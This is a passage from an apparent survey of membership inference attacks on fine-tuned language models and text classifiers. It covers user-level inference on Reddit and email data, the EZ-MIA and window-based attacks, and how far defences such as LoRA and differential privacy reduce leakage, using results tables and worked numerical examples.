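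The team also trained models with nine combinations of settings that all gave ε = 2. For RoBERTa on tweets, the AUC ranged from 0.532 to 0.557 and was highest after ten epochs for every cap on the gradients. More training may therefore leak more information even when the formal guarantee is the same, but the difference is small and the pattern did not appear with film reviews.

### Flan-T5 leaked less from the start

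The results for Flan-T5 on the same tweets show how much the benefit of a defence depends on the model it protects.

| Version | Attack AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no defence | 0.576 | 1.4% | 75.9% |
| Pruning | 0.560 | 2.5% | 60.3% |
| Smaller Flan-T5 | 0.543 | 1.1% | 70.0% |
| LoRA | 0.563 | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Smaller Flan-T5 with LoRA | 0.538 | 1.2% | 69.7% |
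| Prompt tuning | 0.551 | 1.6% | 65.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 0.550 | 1.2% | 73.1% |
| DP-SGD with LoRA, ε = 2 | 0.551 | 1.5% | 71.1% |

Flan-T5 has twice as many parameters as RoBERTa, yet with no defence it leaked about as little as RoBERTa did with LoRA, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to leakage. Adding LoRA lowered the attack's AUC on Flan-T5 by only 0.013, less than the variation between runs, and lowered accuracy by almost 2 points. Prompt tuning, which trains only 30,000 parameters representing a few artificial tokens added to each tweet, reduced leakage by a similarly small amount but lowered accuracy by 10 points. Pruning left the model about as accurate as always choosing the more common label.

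The summary in the paper's appendix lists an AUC of 0.529 and an accuracy of 90.7% for undefended Flan-T5 on tweets. Those are its film-review results, apparently copied into the wrong column. Anyone who used them as the baseline would conclude that differential privacy increased leakage and lowered accuracy by more than 17 points.

### Borderline posts

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for the most exposed posts among the texts that are hardest for a classifier to label. Hate speech has many such cases, because people often disagree about what counts. As with the slang tweet in the LiRA example, if a classifier is confident about a post and other classifiers are not, that suggests it has memorised the post.

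The attacker trains a separate classifier on other data and uses it to pick out borderline posts, those for which it assigns the lowest probability to the correct label. The attacker then compares the target model's confidence in those posts with a reference model's. Hughes and colleagues tried this on Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA to distinguish r/depression posts from posts in other Reddit health forums. The comparison with the reference model had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65 across all posts and reached 0.867 on the borderline ones.

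The AUC of 0.867 probably overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the reference model had been trained on the posts that served as non-members. Its unusually high confidence on those posts made them easier to tell apart from members. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread and the two models memorised equally, removing this advantage would lower the AUC to about 0.71. That would still be higher than the average for all posts, so a developer who uses LoRA should check the hard cases separately.

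### Classifiers that model the tweet itself

RoBERTa learns only to predict a label from a tweet, which makes it a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier learns the joint probability of the tweet and the label. In one design, each training text starts with the label, as in "Hateful: [tweet]". To classify a new tweet, the model scores it with each label in front and chooses the label that gives the higher score.

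These scores can reveal much more than the final probabilities. Suppose a model gives a training tweet log-probabilities of −40 with "hateful" and −43 with "not hateful", and gives an unseen tweet of the same length −60 and −63. Only the difference of 3 between the labels affects the final probabilities, so the model gives "hateful" a 95% probability for both tweets. But an attacker who sees the raw scores also learns that the model assigns the first tweet a much higher probability.

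Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(x)*, compared the two kinds of classifier on public text collections that included hate-speech tweets. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Makroo and colleagues report these average AUCs for attacks that see only the final probabilities and the correct label:

| Classifier | Loss attack | Trained attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 0.60 | 0.62 |
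| Generative, label first | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Generative, diffusion | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Masked-word model | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The generative classifiers leaked more even though the attacker never saw the raw scores. The tweet's predictability cannot fully explain the difference, because it cancels out of the final probabilities. Makroo and colleagues suggest that learning to model the text as well as the label leads to more memorisation overall. In a separate comparison across model sizes, an attack on the raw scores averaged 0.61 for discriminative classifiers, 0.73 for label-first ones and 0.98 for diffusion models.

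Flan-T5 generates text, but its low leakage is consistent with this. Fine-tuning it as a classifier normally trains it only to write the label after reading the tweet, which makes it discriminative for this purpose. Makroo and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so the difference could be larger or smaller after fine-tuning.

How a developer uses a generative classifier can affect its vulnerability to membership inference as much as how they train it. Makroo and colleagues trained models with the label after the text instead of before it. When the models processed the text once and predicted the label, the trained attack had an AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.77 for the label-first design. When the models instead scored the whole text once with each possible label, the AUC rose to 0.95.

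## Detecting whether a Reddit user's comments were used

The attack on the RoBERTa classifier could rarely show that a particular tweet was in the training data. But most people post more than once, and someone who has written 200 comments gives an attacker 200 weak clues about whether the developer trained on anything they wrote.

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In user-level membership inference, the attacker has some of the exact texts that would be in the training set if the person's data were used. In user inference, the attacker has only other texts by the same person. Someone checking whether a company trained on their own old comments can usually find the exact texts, while someone who suspects that a colleague posts on a private forum may have only the colleague's public posts.

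### Why weak signals add up

Suppose an attacker gives every comment a score, and training on a user's comments raises their scores by 0.2 on average. Scores also vary from comment to comment for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, so the rise is almost invisible in any single comment. Averaging many comments shrinks the random variation but not the rise. If the variation is independent from one comment to the next, averaging *m* comments divides its standard deviation by √*m*. For normally distributed scores, that gives these results:

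| Comments averaged | Standard deviation of the average | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 95% |

A user's scores may not be independent. Someone who writes only about cars, for example, uses the same vocabulary in every comment. If fine-tuning has made the model better at car talk in general, all of that person's scores rise together, whether or not the model trained on that person's comments. If each user's scores share an offset of this kind, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across users, the AUC cannot rise above 0.76, however many comments the attacker averages.

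Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted one document from each of thousands of matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Their reference model was the official run, which used the same data except for the inserted documents. The AUC was 0.767 for one document, 0.949 for ten pooled and 0.990 for twenty. No real attacker has such a closely matched reference. When the reference was the published model from just before that training stage, the AUC for ten documents was only 0.771.

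The shared offset was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Training on a scientific paper raised its log-probability by about 0.023 per token more than that of its matched partner, but papers the model had never trained on gained 0.042 per token, apparently because it had trained on other papers. An attacker who ignored this offset could wrongly conclude that a model was trained on particular texts when it was only trained on similar ones. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) describes the usual precaution of comparing the suspect collection's scores with those of known non-members in a statistical test. As in the membership game, the non-members have to come from the same population as the suspect collection.

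### An audit that uses only word ranks

In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) designed a user-level attack for people who want to check whether somebody has trained a model on their words. The auditor has the user's comments and can query the model, which returns only a ranked list of possible next words, without their probabilities.

Song and Shmatikov's target model for Reddit was a next-word predictor of the kind found in phone keyboards. It was a single-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They trained it from scratch for 30 epochs on comments by 300 people, drawn from 83,293 Reddit users who had each posted between 150 and 500 times in November 2017, with an average of 247 posts.

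The audit has four steps.

1. For each word in the user's comments, the auditor gives the model the words before it and notes the actual word's rank in the model's list.
2. The auditor divides the possible ranks into equal ranges and counts how many words fall into each. These counts form a histogram.
3. The auditor trains ten shadow models on known users, makes a histogram for every shadow user, and trains a simple classifier to tell members' histograms from non-members'.
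4. The classifier judges the histogram that the target model produced for the user in question.

Here is an invented pair of histograms for a user who has written 1,000 words:

| Rank of the actual word | Count if the user is a non-member | Count if the user is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 900 | 930 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 25 | 16 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 15 | 9 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 10 | 5 |

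No single word in this example would show whether the user's comments were used, since many words in a non-member's comments also rank high. The evidence is that fewer of the words in a member's comments rank very low.

The attack also worked with shadow models trained on Wikipedia text, which Song and Shmatikov cut into random portions to stand in for users. When the target model returned its 500 most likely words, the AUC was 0.998 with Reddit shadow models and 0.992 with Wikipedia ones, although the TPR fell from 97% to 82%. As in *ML-Leaks*, the signs of memorisation carried over from one kind of data to another. Using a different type of network and different training settings for the shadow models also had little effect on the attack, which had an AUC of 0.993.

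### Why rare words give users away

By the usual test, the LSTM was not overfitted. It predicted 18.4% of words correctly in its training comments and 20.6% in comments by other people. Its perplexity was 102 on the training comments and 113 on the others, a difference in loss of only about 0.10.

Song and Shmatikov traced the leak to uncommon words. The most frequent fifth of the vocabulary made up 87% of the training text, and the model gave those words nearly the same probabilities in training comments as in new ones. If the frequent words contributed nothing to the gap, an average difference of 0.10 in natural log probability over all words means a difference of about 0.8 over the remaining 13%. Training would then have more than doubled an uncommon word's probability, on average, in the contexts where the model had seen it.

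Uncommon words, like unusual records, are exposed because few other examples teach the model the same thing. Accuracy does not reflect this, because memorisation might move a word from rank 3,000 to rank 800 without making it the model's first guess. Song and Shmatikov also switched off random parts of the network and found that accuracy fell faster on less common words than on the most common 10%. They take this as a sign that the model stores uncommon words in a few specific units, as expected if it memorised them.

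An auditor can use this to choose which texts to query the model with. Song and Shmatikov added up the frequencies of the words in each text and picked the texts with the lowest totals. One such text gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and eight gave almost perfect results. With randomly chosen texts, the audit did poorly with fewer than eight. Adding up frequencies also favours short texts, so rarity may not fully explain why the selection works.

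### How far the audit reaches

With the full ranking of the vocabulary and no limit on queries, the audit classified all 300 members and 300 non-members correctly, for an AUC of 1. Its accuracy fell as the training set grew. With fewer than 1,000 users, every measure stayed at or above 0.95. With 4,000 users, the AUC was around 0.9, but precision was below 80%, so more than one in five people flagged were non-members, even though half of the candidates tested were members. Performance fell further at 10,000 users, and Song and Shmatikov expected the method to fail on models trained on many tens of thousands of users.

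The length of the list that the model returns mattered even more.

| Words returned by the Reddit model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 0.602 |
| 50 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 0.788 |
| 500 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

A keyboard that shows three suggestions would therefore reveal very little to this audit, because the words that carry the evidence almost never rank in the top three. However, the audit reached an AUC of 0.785 on a model that Song and Shmatikov trained to translate talks from English to French, even when the model returned only one word at each step.

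To test how much the audit depends on exact wording, they also machine-translated Reddit comments into Japanese and back, which left some barely intelligible, and audited the model with the results. The AUC was 0.858 with Google's translator and 0.782 with Yandex's, so members still tended to score higher than non-members. But the classifier, which was trained on clean text, labeled almost everyone a non-member. Its TPR was 17% with Google's version and 1% with Yandex's.

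The study tested one defence, user-level differential privacy, which limits the influence of everything a person wrote rather than of each comment. Song and Shmatikov trained a word predictor with this defence on 5,000 Reddit users, with ε of about 4.1, and the audit did no better than guessing. But the model predicted only 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on 100 users. The audit failed partly because the model hardly ever predicted uncommon words, which provide the evidence that a user's comments were used.

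### Attacking with comments the model never saw

In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) assume the attacker has only a few comments by the user, none of which the developer trained on. The attacker must judge whether the developer trained on other comments by that user. Training shadow models would require a lot of each user's writing and far too much computation, so the attack uses only the target model and one reference model.

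For comments *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the score is

(1/*m*) × Σ log[*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *p*_ref(*x*ᵢ)]

where *p* is the probability the fine-tuned model gives a comment and *p*_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. In the main experiments, the reference was the base model before fine-tuning. Suppose an attacker has three comments, with these invented log-probabilities:

| Comment | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
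|---|---|---|---|
| First | −840 | −805 | 35 |
| Second | −910 | −892 | 18 |
| Third | −1,020 | −989 | 31 |

The score is 28. As with the tweets, much of that comes from the model's general improvement on this kind of text. If users outside the training data average 25, only the difference of 3 is evidence that this user's comments were used.

The score measures only whether a user's comments look more like the output of the fine-tuned model or of the reference model. The likelihood ratio is the best possible test for that question. It is a good test of whether the developer trained on the user only if two comments by one person are, on average, more alike than two comments by different people. The calculation also treats a user's comments as independent, which Kandpal and colleagues admit is not always true.

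### Which users are easiest to detect

Kandpal and colleagues derived limits on the score a user can expect. Let α be the user's share of the fine-tuning data, *D* the distribution of texts this user writes, and *R* the distribution of texts by everyone else. Their Proposition 1 is

ln α + KL(*D* ‖ *R*) < expected score ≤ α × χ²(*D* ‖ *R*)

KL and χ² are standard measures of how much two distributions differ, and both are zero when the distributions are identical. The result assumes that the fine-tuned model has learned the full mixture of users perfectly, and that the reference model has learned the same mixture without this user.

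To derive the upper limit, let *r* be the probability that this user writes a given text divided by the probability that other people write it. The fine-tuned model mixes the user's texts with everyone else's in the proportions α and 1 − α, so it makes the text 1 + α(*r* − 1) times as probable as the reference does. The logarithm of 1 + *t* is at most *t*, so the score for the text is at most α(*r* − 1). The average of *r* − 1 over the user's own texts is χ², so their average score is at most αχ².

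For example, a user might sign half of their comments "cheers from Leeds", a phrase found in 1% of other people's comments, and otherwise write like everybody else. Signed comments then have *r* = 50. If the user supplied 1% of the training data, the fine-tuned model makes signed comments 1.49 times as probable as the reference does and leaves unsigned ones almost unchanged. The expected score is about 0.20, just under the limit of 0.24. If the user supplied 0.01% of the data, the expected score falls to about 0.002. If the user signed no more often than anyone else, the expected score would be zero, whatever their share of the data.

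A user is therefore most exposed if they contribute a lot of the data and write unlike other people. The lower limit is less helpful because it is often negative. It guarantees a positive score only when the KL term exceeds −ln α, which is about 7.9 for a user who supplied one part in 2,600 of the data. The proposition also does not predict an AUC, because it describes the average score but not the spread of scores.

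### Results on Reddit, news and email

The Reddit data came from comments posted between September 2015 and February 2016. Kandpal and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 250 tokens, likely bots and moderators, and users with fewer than 100 remaining comments. That left about a million comments by 5,194 people, with a median of 144 per person. They fine-tuned all the weights of the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on comments from half of these people and kept the other half as non-members. The attacker received a tenth of each person's comments, about 14 for the median user, none of which were used in training.

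They repeated the experiment on emails by Enron employees, abstracts of scientific papers, and news articles, where each website counted as a "user".

| Dataset | Users | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Scientific abstracts | 16,511 | 0.57 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| News websites | 2,839 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Enron emails | 136 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% |

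On Reddit, at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack would have flagged about 38 of the 2,597 members along with 26 non-members. This is barely better than guessing, and too weak to support a claim that any particular user's comments were used.

The order of the datasets roughly fits the proposition. Each Enron employee supplied a large share of a small collection, and emails contain names, addresses and signatures. A Reddit user supplied perhaps 0.04% of the data and may differ from other users only in favourite subjects and phrasing. When Kandpal and colleagues used a smaller Reddit collection, with 2,774 users and comments from four months instead of six, the AUC rose to 0.60.

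Giving the attacker more texts helped less than averaging would suggest. For news websites, the AUC was 0.62 with one article and 0.68 with 50. If the articles' scores had been independent and normally distributed, 50 articles would have given an AUC of about 0.98. Most of the noise must therefore be shared by all the articles from a website, like the car enthusiast's offset.

Some Reddit users are also much easier to detect than the average. To imitate them, Kandpal and colleagues created canary users by copying a phrase from each real user's writing and inserting it into all of that user's comments. A ten-token phrase raised the AUC on Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65, and a five-token phrase raised it on news from 0.63 to 0.69. Someone who ends every post with the same sign-off takes on a similar risk.

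Using GPT-2 instead of the base model as the reference model lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.74 on the emails but made almost no difference on news. The size of the target model did not matter in the only comparison, where the AUC on news was 0.65 against a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, ten times as many as the smaller target.

### Overfitting to people

Kandpal and colleagues attribute these results to *user-level overfitting*, in which a model learns the habits of the people in its training set better than those of people outside it. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the results, since the comments the attacker used were never in the training data. The user-level generalisation gap is the model's average loss on new comments by people outside the training set minus its average loss on new comments by people in it.

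During fine-tuning, the loss on new texts by training users kept falling while the loss on texts by other users rose. The attack's AUC rose with the gap between these losses, and the rank correlation between the AUC and the gap was at least 99.4% on every dataset. This is partly expected, because the attack subtracts the base model's fixed loss from the target model's, which makes the average difference in score between members and non-members nearly the same quantity as the gap. The AUC and the gap also both rise during training, which pushes any rank correlation between them towards 100%.

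Developers decide when to stop training by measuring the model's loss on validation data, which they hold back from training. If they hold back some comments from every user, the validation loss keeps improving while the model overfits to those users. Kandpal and colleagues selected their target models this way. Holding back all the comments from some users instead reveals the overfitting.

### What the defences achieved

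Kandpal and colleagues tried five ways of reducing the risk.

**Early stopping.** The attack reached 95% of its final AUC 18% of the way through training on Reddit and 5% of the way on news. The overall validation loss kept falling well after that, so a developer who stopped earlier would give up accuracy. The 95% figure understates the benefit of early stopping, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. On Reddit, 95% of the final AUC of 0.56 is 0.53, so stopping at that point would have removed about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, compared with about a fifth on news.

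Limiting the number of training examples per user protected users best. For canary users in the news data, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 training articles each to almost 0.5 with five, and the trend on Reddit was similar. However, a limit discards most of the data. The roughly 2,600 Reddit users in the training set had each written at least 100 comments, and a limit of five would have left about 13,000 comments in total. This makes such a strict limit practical only for developers with a very large number of users.

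About 11% of the news articles were exact duplicates of another article from the same website, and many of these were scraping errors such as subscription notices. Removing the duplicates lowered the attack's AUC from 0.66 to 0.59 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 4.3% to 1.8%. The attack still worked on the emails, which contained no exact duplicates, so duplicates make the attack more effective but are not the reason it works.

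Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, made no difference on news when used without added noise. The canary users' texts did not produce unusually large gradients, so the cap affected them no more than other users' texts.

**Post-level differential privacy.** They tested this on the Enron emails.

| Training | Loss on validation emails | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
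| No differential privacy | 2.43 | 0.881 | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| ε = 32 | 2.67 | 0.679 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| ε = 8 | 2.71 | 0.667 | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| ε = 2 | 2.77 | 0.647 | 8.8% | 11.8% |

The AUC fell a long way, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% doubled, from 4.4% to 8.8% at ε = 2. This is weak evidence that the defence exposed the people it was least able to protect, because only 68 employees were members and the attack identified six of them instead of three. There were also only 68 non-members, so an FPR of 1% allows no false positives, and a single unusual non-member can set the threshold. At an FPR of 5%, the number of members identified fell from 19 to eight, which is somewhat firmer evidence that the defence helped.

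The low leakage may have little to do with the privacy guarantee. The model with ε = 32 leaked about as little as the one with ε = 2, and neither had learned much from the emails. Ordinary training reached a lower loss than the ε = 32 model within a third of an epoch. A model that has barely adapted to its users' text can leak little about them, with or without noise. Post-level privacy also limits the influence of only one email, so the protection weakens with each additional email from the same person, and the median Enron employee had sent 279.

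Kandpal and colleagues conclude that large language models need user-level differential privacy, and *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) has since tested two ways of providing it.

### Why the two Reddit results differ

One study reports an AUC of 1 on Reddit and the other 0.56. They differ in almost every respect.

| | Song and Shmatikov | Kandpal and colleagues |
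|---|---|---|
| Attacker's texts | The user's training comments | Other comments by the same user |
| Comments per user | Up to 500 | About 14 for the median user |
| Target | Small LSTM | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters |
| Training | From scratch, 30 epochs | Fine-tuning, at most 10 epochs |
| Users in training data | 300 in the main test | About 2,600 |
| Attack | Classifier trained on ten shadow models | Average log-ratio, one reference model |
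| AUC | 1 | 0.56 |

The number of users explains only a little. Song and Shmatikov still reached an AUC of about 0.9 with 4,000 users, more users than GPT-Neo was trained on.

The choice of texts probably matters most. An attacker with the exact comments can detect memorised wording, such as an uncommon word where the model saw it before, whereas new comments by the same person share only topics and style with the training data. The translation test supports this. Garbling the wording cut the TPR from 100% to 17% or less, although some of that drop occurred because the classifier was trained on clean text. Song and Shmatikov also tested audits where up to half of a user's texts had not been in the training data. Precision and AUC stayed high, but the queries for every user still included many exact texts.

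The training differed in ways that favoured the earlier attack. The LSTM was trained from scratch on comments from a few hundred users, with 30 passes over the data. GPT-Neo had already been trained on a broad range of English text, perhaps including some of the same Reddit comments, so it had less to learn from each user. The attacks also differ. A histogram lets the classifier focus on the ranks where memorisation appears, while the average log-ratio combines the uncommon words with many common ones that contain no evidence.

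Song and Shmatikov tested the membership of Reddit users who were real accounts. Kandpal and colleagues mention another difference, that the "users" in this earlier study were random slices of data and not real people. This is true only of the stand-in users that Song and Shmatikov made from Wikipedia and other reference texts.

Neither study changed one factor at a time, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. The AUC of 0.56 should reassure people who fear that a stranger could detect them from their style alone. But it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with access to the model's probabilities and a full archive of someone's comments, which is easy to collect on Reddit.

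### Later work

Research on detecting users remains a small part of the field. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes membership inference studies as mostly about single samples. The 2026 experiment on OLMo 2 did not test users, but three of its results are relevant to detecting them.

Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that the effect on a paper's log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Someone who posts the same complaint in eight forums could become much easier to detect.

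Second, forum posts were easier to identify than papers when the attacker set a separate threshold for each kind of text. With one threshold for all kinds of text, the attack caught 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. With a threshold set on other posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, it caught 52% of the StackExchange members. This result again relied on the perfect reference model. With separate thresholds and a reference model that an attacker could train from the published recipe, the attack caught 8.2% of members across all kinds of text.

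Third, further training erased much of the evidence. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end, because the model went on to train on billions of other tokens. Fine-tuning on posts is usually the last or nearly the last training step, so less of the trace fades.

Users can also leave stronger evidence on purpose. *Ghost Sentence* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised July 2025) proposes that people repeat a personal passphrase in their posts and later check whether a model reproduces it. In one test with about 1.8 million training examples, 11 of 16 users found their data this way. The method makes deliberate use of the canary users' weakness, and it works on a chatbot that returns only text. But it helps only people who planned ahead, and anyone who searched for the phrase could link the accounts where a person had used it.

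## Attacks that compare a fine-tuned model with its base model token by token

In the word predictor that Song and Shmatikov audited, most of the evidence of membership came from uncommon words. An attack that averages the loss over a whole text dilutes that evidence. Suppose training on a 100-token comment raises the log-probability of three of its tokens by 1 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by only 0.03. If fine-tuning also raises the log-probability of a hashtag by 4 in every comment, the hashtag adds 0.04 to the average of any 100-token comment that contains it once, including non-members.

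As with GPT-2 fine-tuned on tweets, subtracting the base model's loss does not remove this effect. Two attacks from January 2026, EZ-MIA and WBC, also compare the target with its base model, but on individual tokens or short runs of tokens instead of one overall average.

### EZ-MIA: looking where the model is wrong

Ilić and colleagues built EZ-MIA (for "error zone") around the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. They reason that training has the most effect on tokens the model predicts badly, because each training step pushes up the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If *p* is 0.95, the push is 0.05, and if *p* is 0.02, the push is 0.98. The model may still predict these tokens badly after training, but less badly than before.

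They checked this on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Where the model's top prediction was wrong, fine-tuning had moved the actual token up the ranking 69% of the time in members and 52% of the time in non-members. Where the top prediction was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the text through the target and the base model and notes each token's log-probability under both.
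2. The attacker keeps only the error positions, where the target's most probable token is not the actual one.
3. At each error position, the attacker subtracts the base model's log-probability from the target's. The increases add up to *P*, and the sizes of the decreases add up to *N*.
4. The attacker calculates EZ = *P*/*N* and answers "member" if the result exceeds a threshold.

Here are invented probabilities for the post "the vet said my cat is lonely", which is a member:

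| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Top prediction right? | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0.04 | No | −0.22 |
| vet | 0.001 | 0.003 | No | +1.10 |
| said | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes | +0.41 |
| my | 0.10 | 0.20 | No | +0.69 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.45 | Yes | +0.41 |
| is | 0.15 | 0.10 | No | −0.41 |
| lonely | 0.002 | 0.006 | No | +1.10 |

The attack ignores "said" and "cat". *P* is 1.10 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.89 and *N* is 0.22 + 0.41 = 0.63, so the score, *P*/*N*, is 4.6. Dividing by *N* makes texts comparable, because a post full of slang tends to have large changes in both directions, and the ratio stays the same if every change doubles.

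The choice of positions seems to matter more than the choice of formula. In a test on BBC news articles with GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the AUC was 0.895 using error positions and 0.797 using the other positions. Using the share of error positions where the probability had risen gave an AUC of 0.904, slightly better than the ratio.

### How much EZ-MIA detects

Ilić and colleagues ran the main tests on short news items (AG News), BBC articles (XSum) and Wikipedia, with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for Llama-2-7B. The last column gives EZ-MIA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, and the other percentages are TPRs at 1% FPR. SPV-MIA is Fu and colleagues' attack, described below.

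| Target and text | Loss alone | Average change from base model | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA | EZ-MIA at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 4.1% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2, short news | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-2, BBC articles | 5.5% | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| Llama-2 with LoRA, Wikipedia | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama-2 with LoRA, short news | 1.6% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% | 14.6% |
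| Llama-2 with LoRA, BBC articles | 1.9% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The results in the second and fourth columns come from the same two models and the same probabilities. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, averaging the changes would have identified about one member in twenty, while EZ-MIA identified two in three.

None of this text came from social media. The closest material was a set of Enron emails, on which Ilić and colleagues tested four other models with 82 million to 14 billion parameters. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.89, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 1.7% to 3.4%. On scientific abstracts, the same models gave TPRs of 4.6% to 46.4%. The large gains on news may therefore not carry over to informal writing, even when the AUC is high.

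A larger training set also weakened the attack. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA on Wikipedia, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 members to 0.724 with 250,000. The average change from the base model fell from 0.684 to 0.595.

### The window-based attack on Reddit posts

Chen and colleagues tested their attack, WBC (for "window-based comparison"), on Reddit. They fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for three epochs on 10,000 Reddit posts, and held out another 10,000 as non-members. They used only posts of at least 512 tokens and cut each to 512.

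| Attack on Reddit posts | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.510 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Average change from base model | 0.708 | 16.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| SPV-MIA | 0.758 | 36.8% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| WBC | 0.836 | 46.3% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

At an FPR of 1%, WBC would flag about 670 of the 10,000 members and 100 non-members. Its lead over SPV-MIA at that rate is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. At 0.1%, it would flag about 20 members and 10 non-members. So even with long posts and full fine-tuning, WBC could confidently identify few posts as members.

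The AUC is still striking because the model was hardly overfitted by the usual measure. Its perplexity was 11.87 on the training posts and 12.07 on other posts, a generalisation gap of less than 0.02.

WBC is based on a study of about ten million token-level changes in loss after Pythia-2.8B was fine-tuned on synthetic school lessons. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token in members and 0.331 in non-members. The largest falls were about equally common in both. Chen and colleagues explain that a token's loss falls that far only if the token recurs throughout the training data, so it probably reflects the subject rather than one text. Members and non-members differed most at tokens where fine-tuning increased the loss, with smaller increases in members.

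To limit the influence of the largest changes, WBC compares the two models' losses over short windows of text. The attacker slides a window along the text and adds up the losses inside it under each model. If the base model's total is higher by any amount, the window counts as one sign of membership. The attacker calculates the share of windows that meet this condition, repeats this for ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens, and averages the ten shares.

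An invented non-member post, "sunday roast and a long nap #blessed", serves as a comparison for the vet post. In this hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises the hashtag's log-probability by 3.9 and lowers those of the other six words by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the model's top prediction is wrong every time.

| Score | Vet post (member) | Roast post (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change per token | 0.44 | 0.41 |
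| EZ | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Windows of three tokens voting "member" | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Because of the hashtag, the two posts get the same score from an attack that averages over tokens, and nearly the same score from EZ-MIA. In an attack that counts one vote per window of tokens, the hashtag can affect only the windows that contain it, and each of those counts as one vote however large the change.

When Chen and colleagues averaged the window totals instead of counting votes, the mean AUC across the datasets they compared fell from 0.835 to 0.728. Short windows worked better than long ones. On the lessons, four-token windows gave an AUC of 0.834 and 32-token windows gave 0.702, while all ten sizes together gave 0.837. Chen and colleagues describe the windows as capturing memorised phrases, but in their data the extreme changes were scattered almost at random along the text. The windows more likely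 help because adding up a few neighbouring tokens smooths out some of the noise. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar vote in SAMA, which compares sets of masked tokens instead of windows.

It is not clear which of the two new attacks is stronger, because neither paper tests the other's attack and their target models differ greatly. Against GPT-2 fine-tuned on the lessons, WBC had an AUC of 0.505, no better than guessing. EZ-MIA had an AUC of at least 0.95 against GPT-2 on all three main datasets, but even the plain loss attack reached 0.73 to 0.74 there, so those models had memorised much more.

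### How much LoRA reduces the leak

LoRA made a large difference to EZ-MIA. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on BBC articles, with LoRA and without it.

| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
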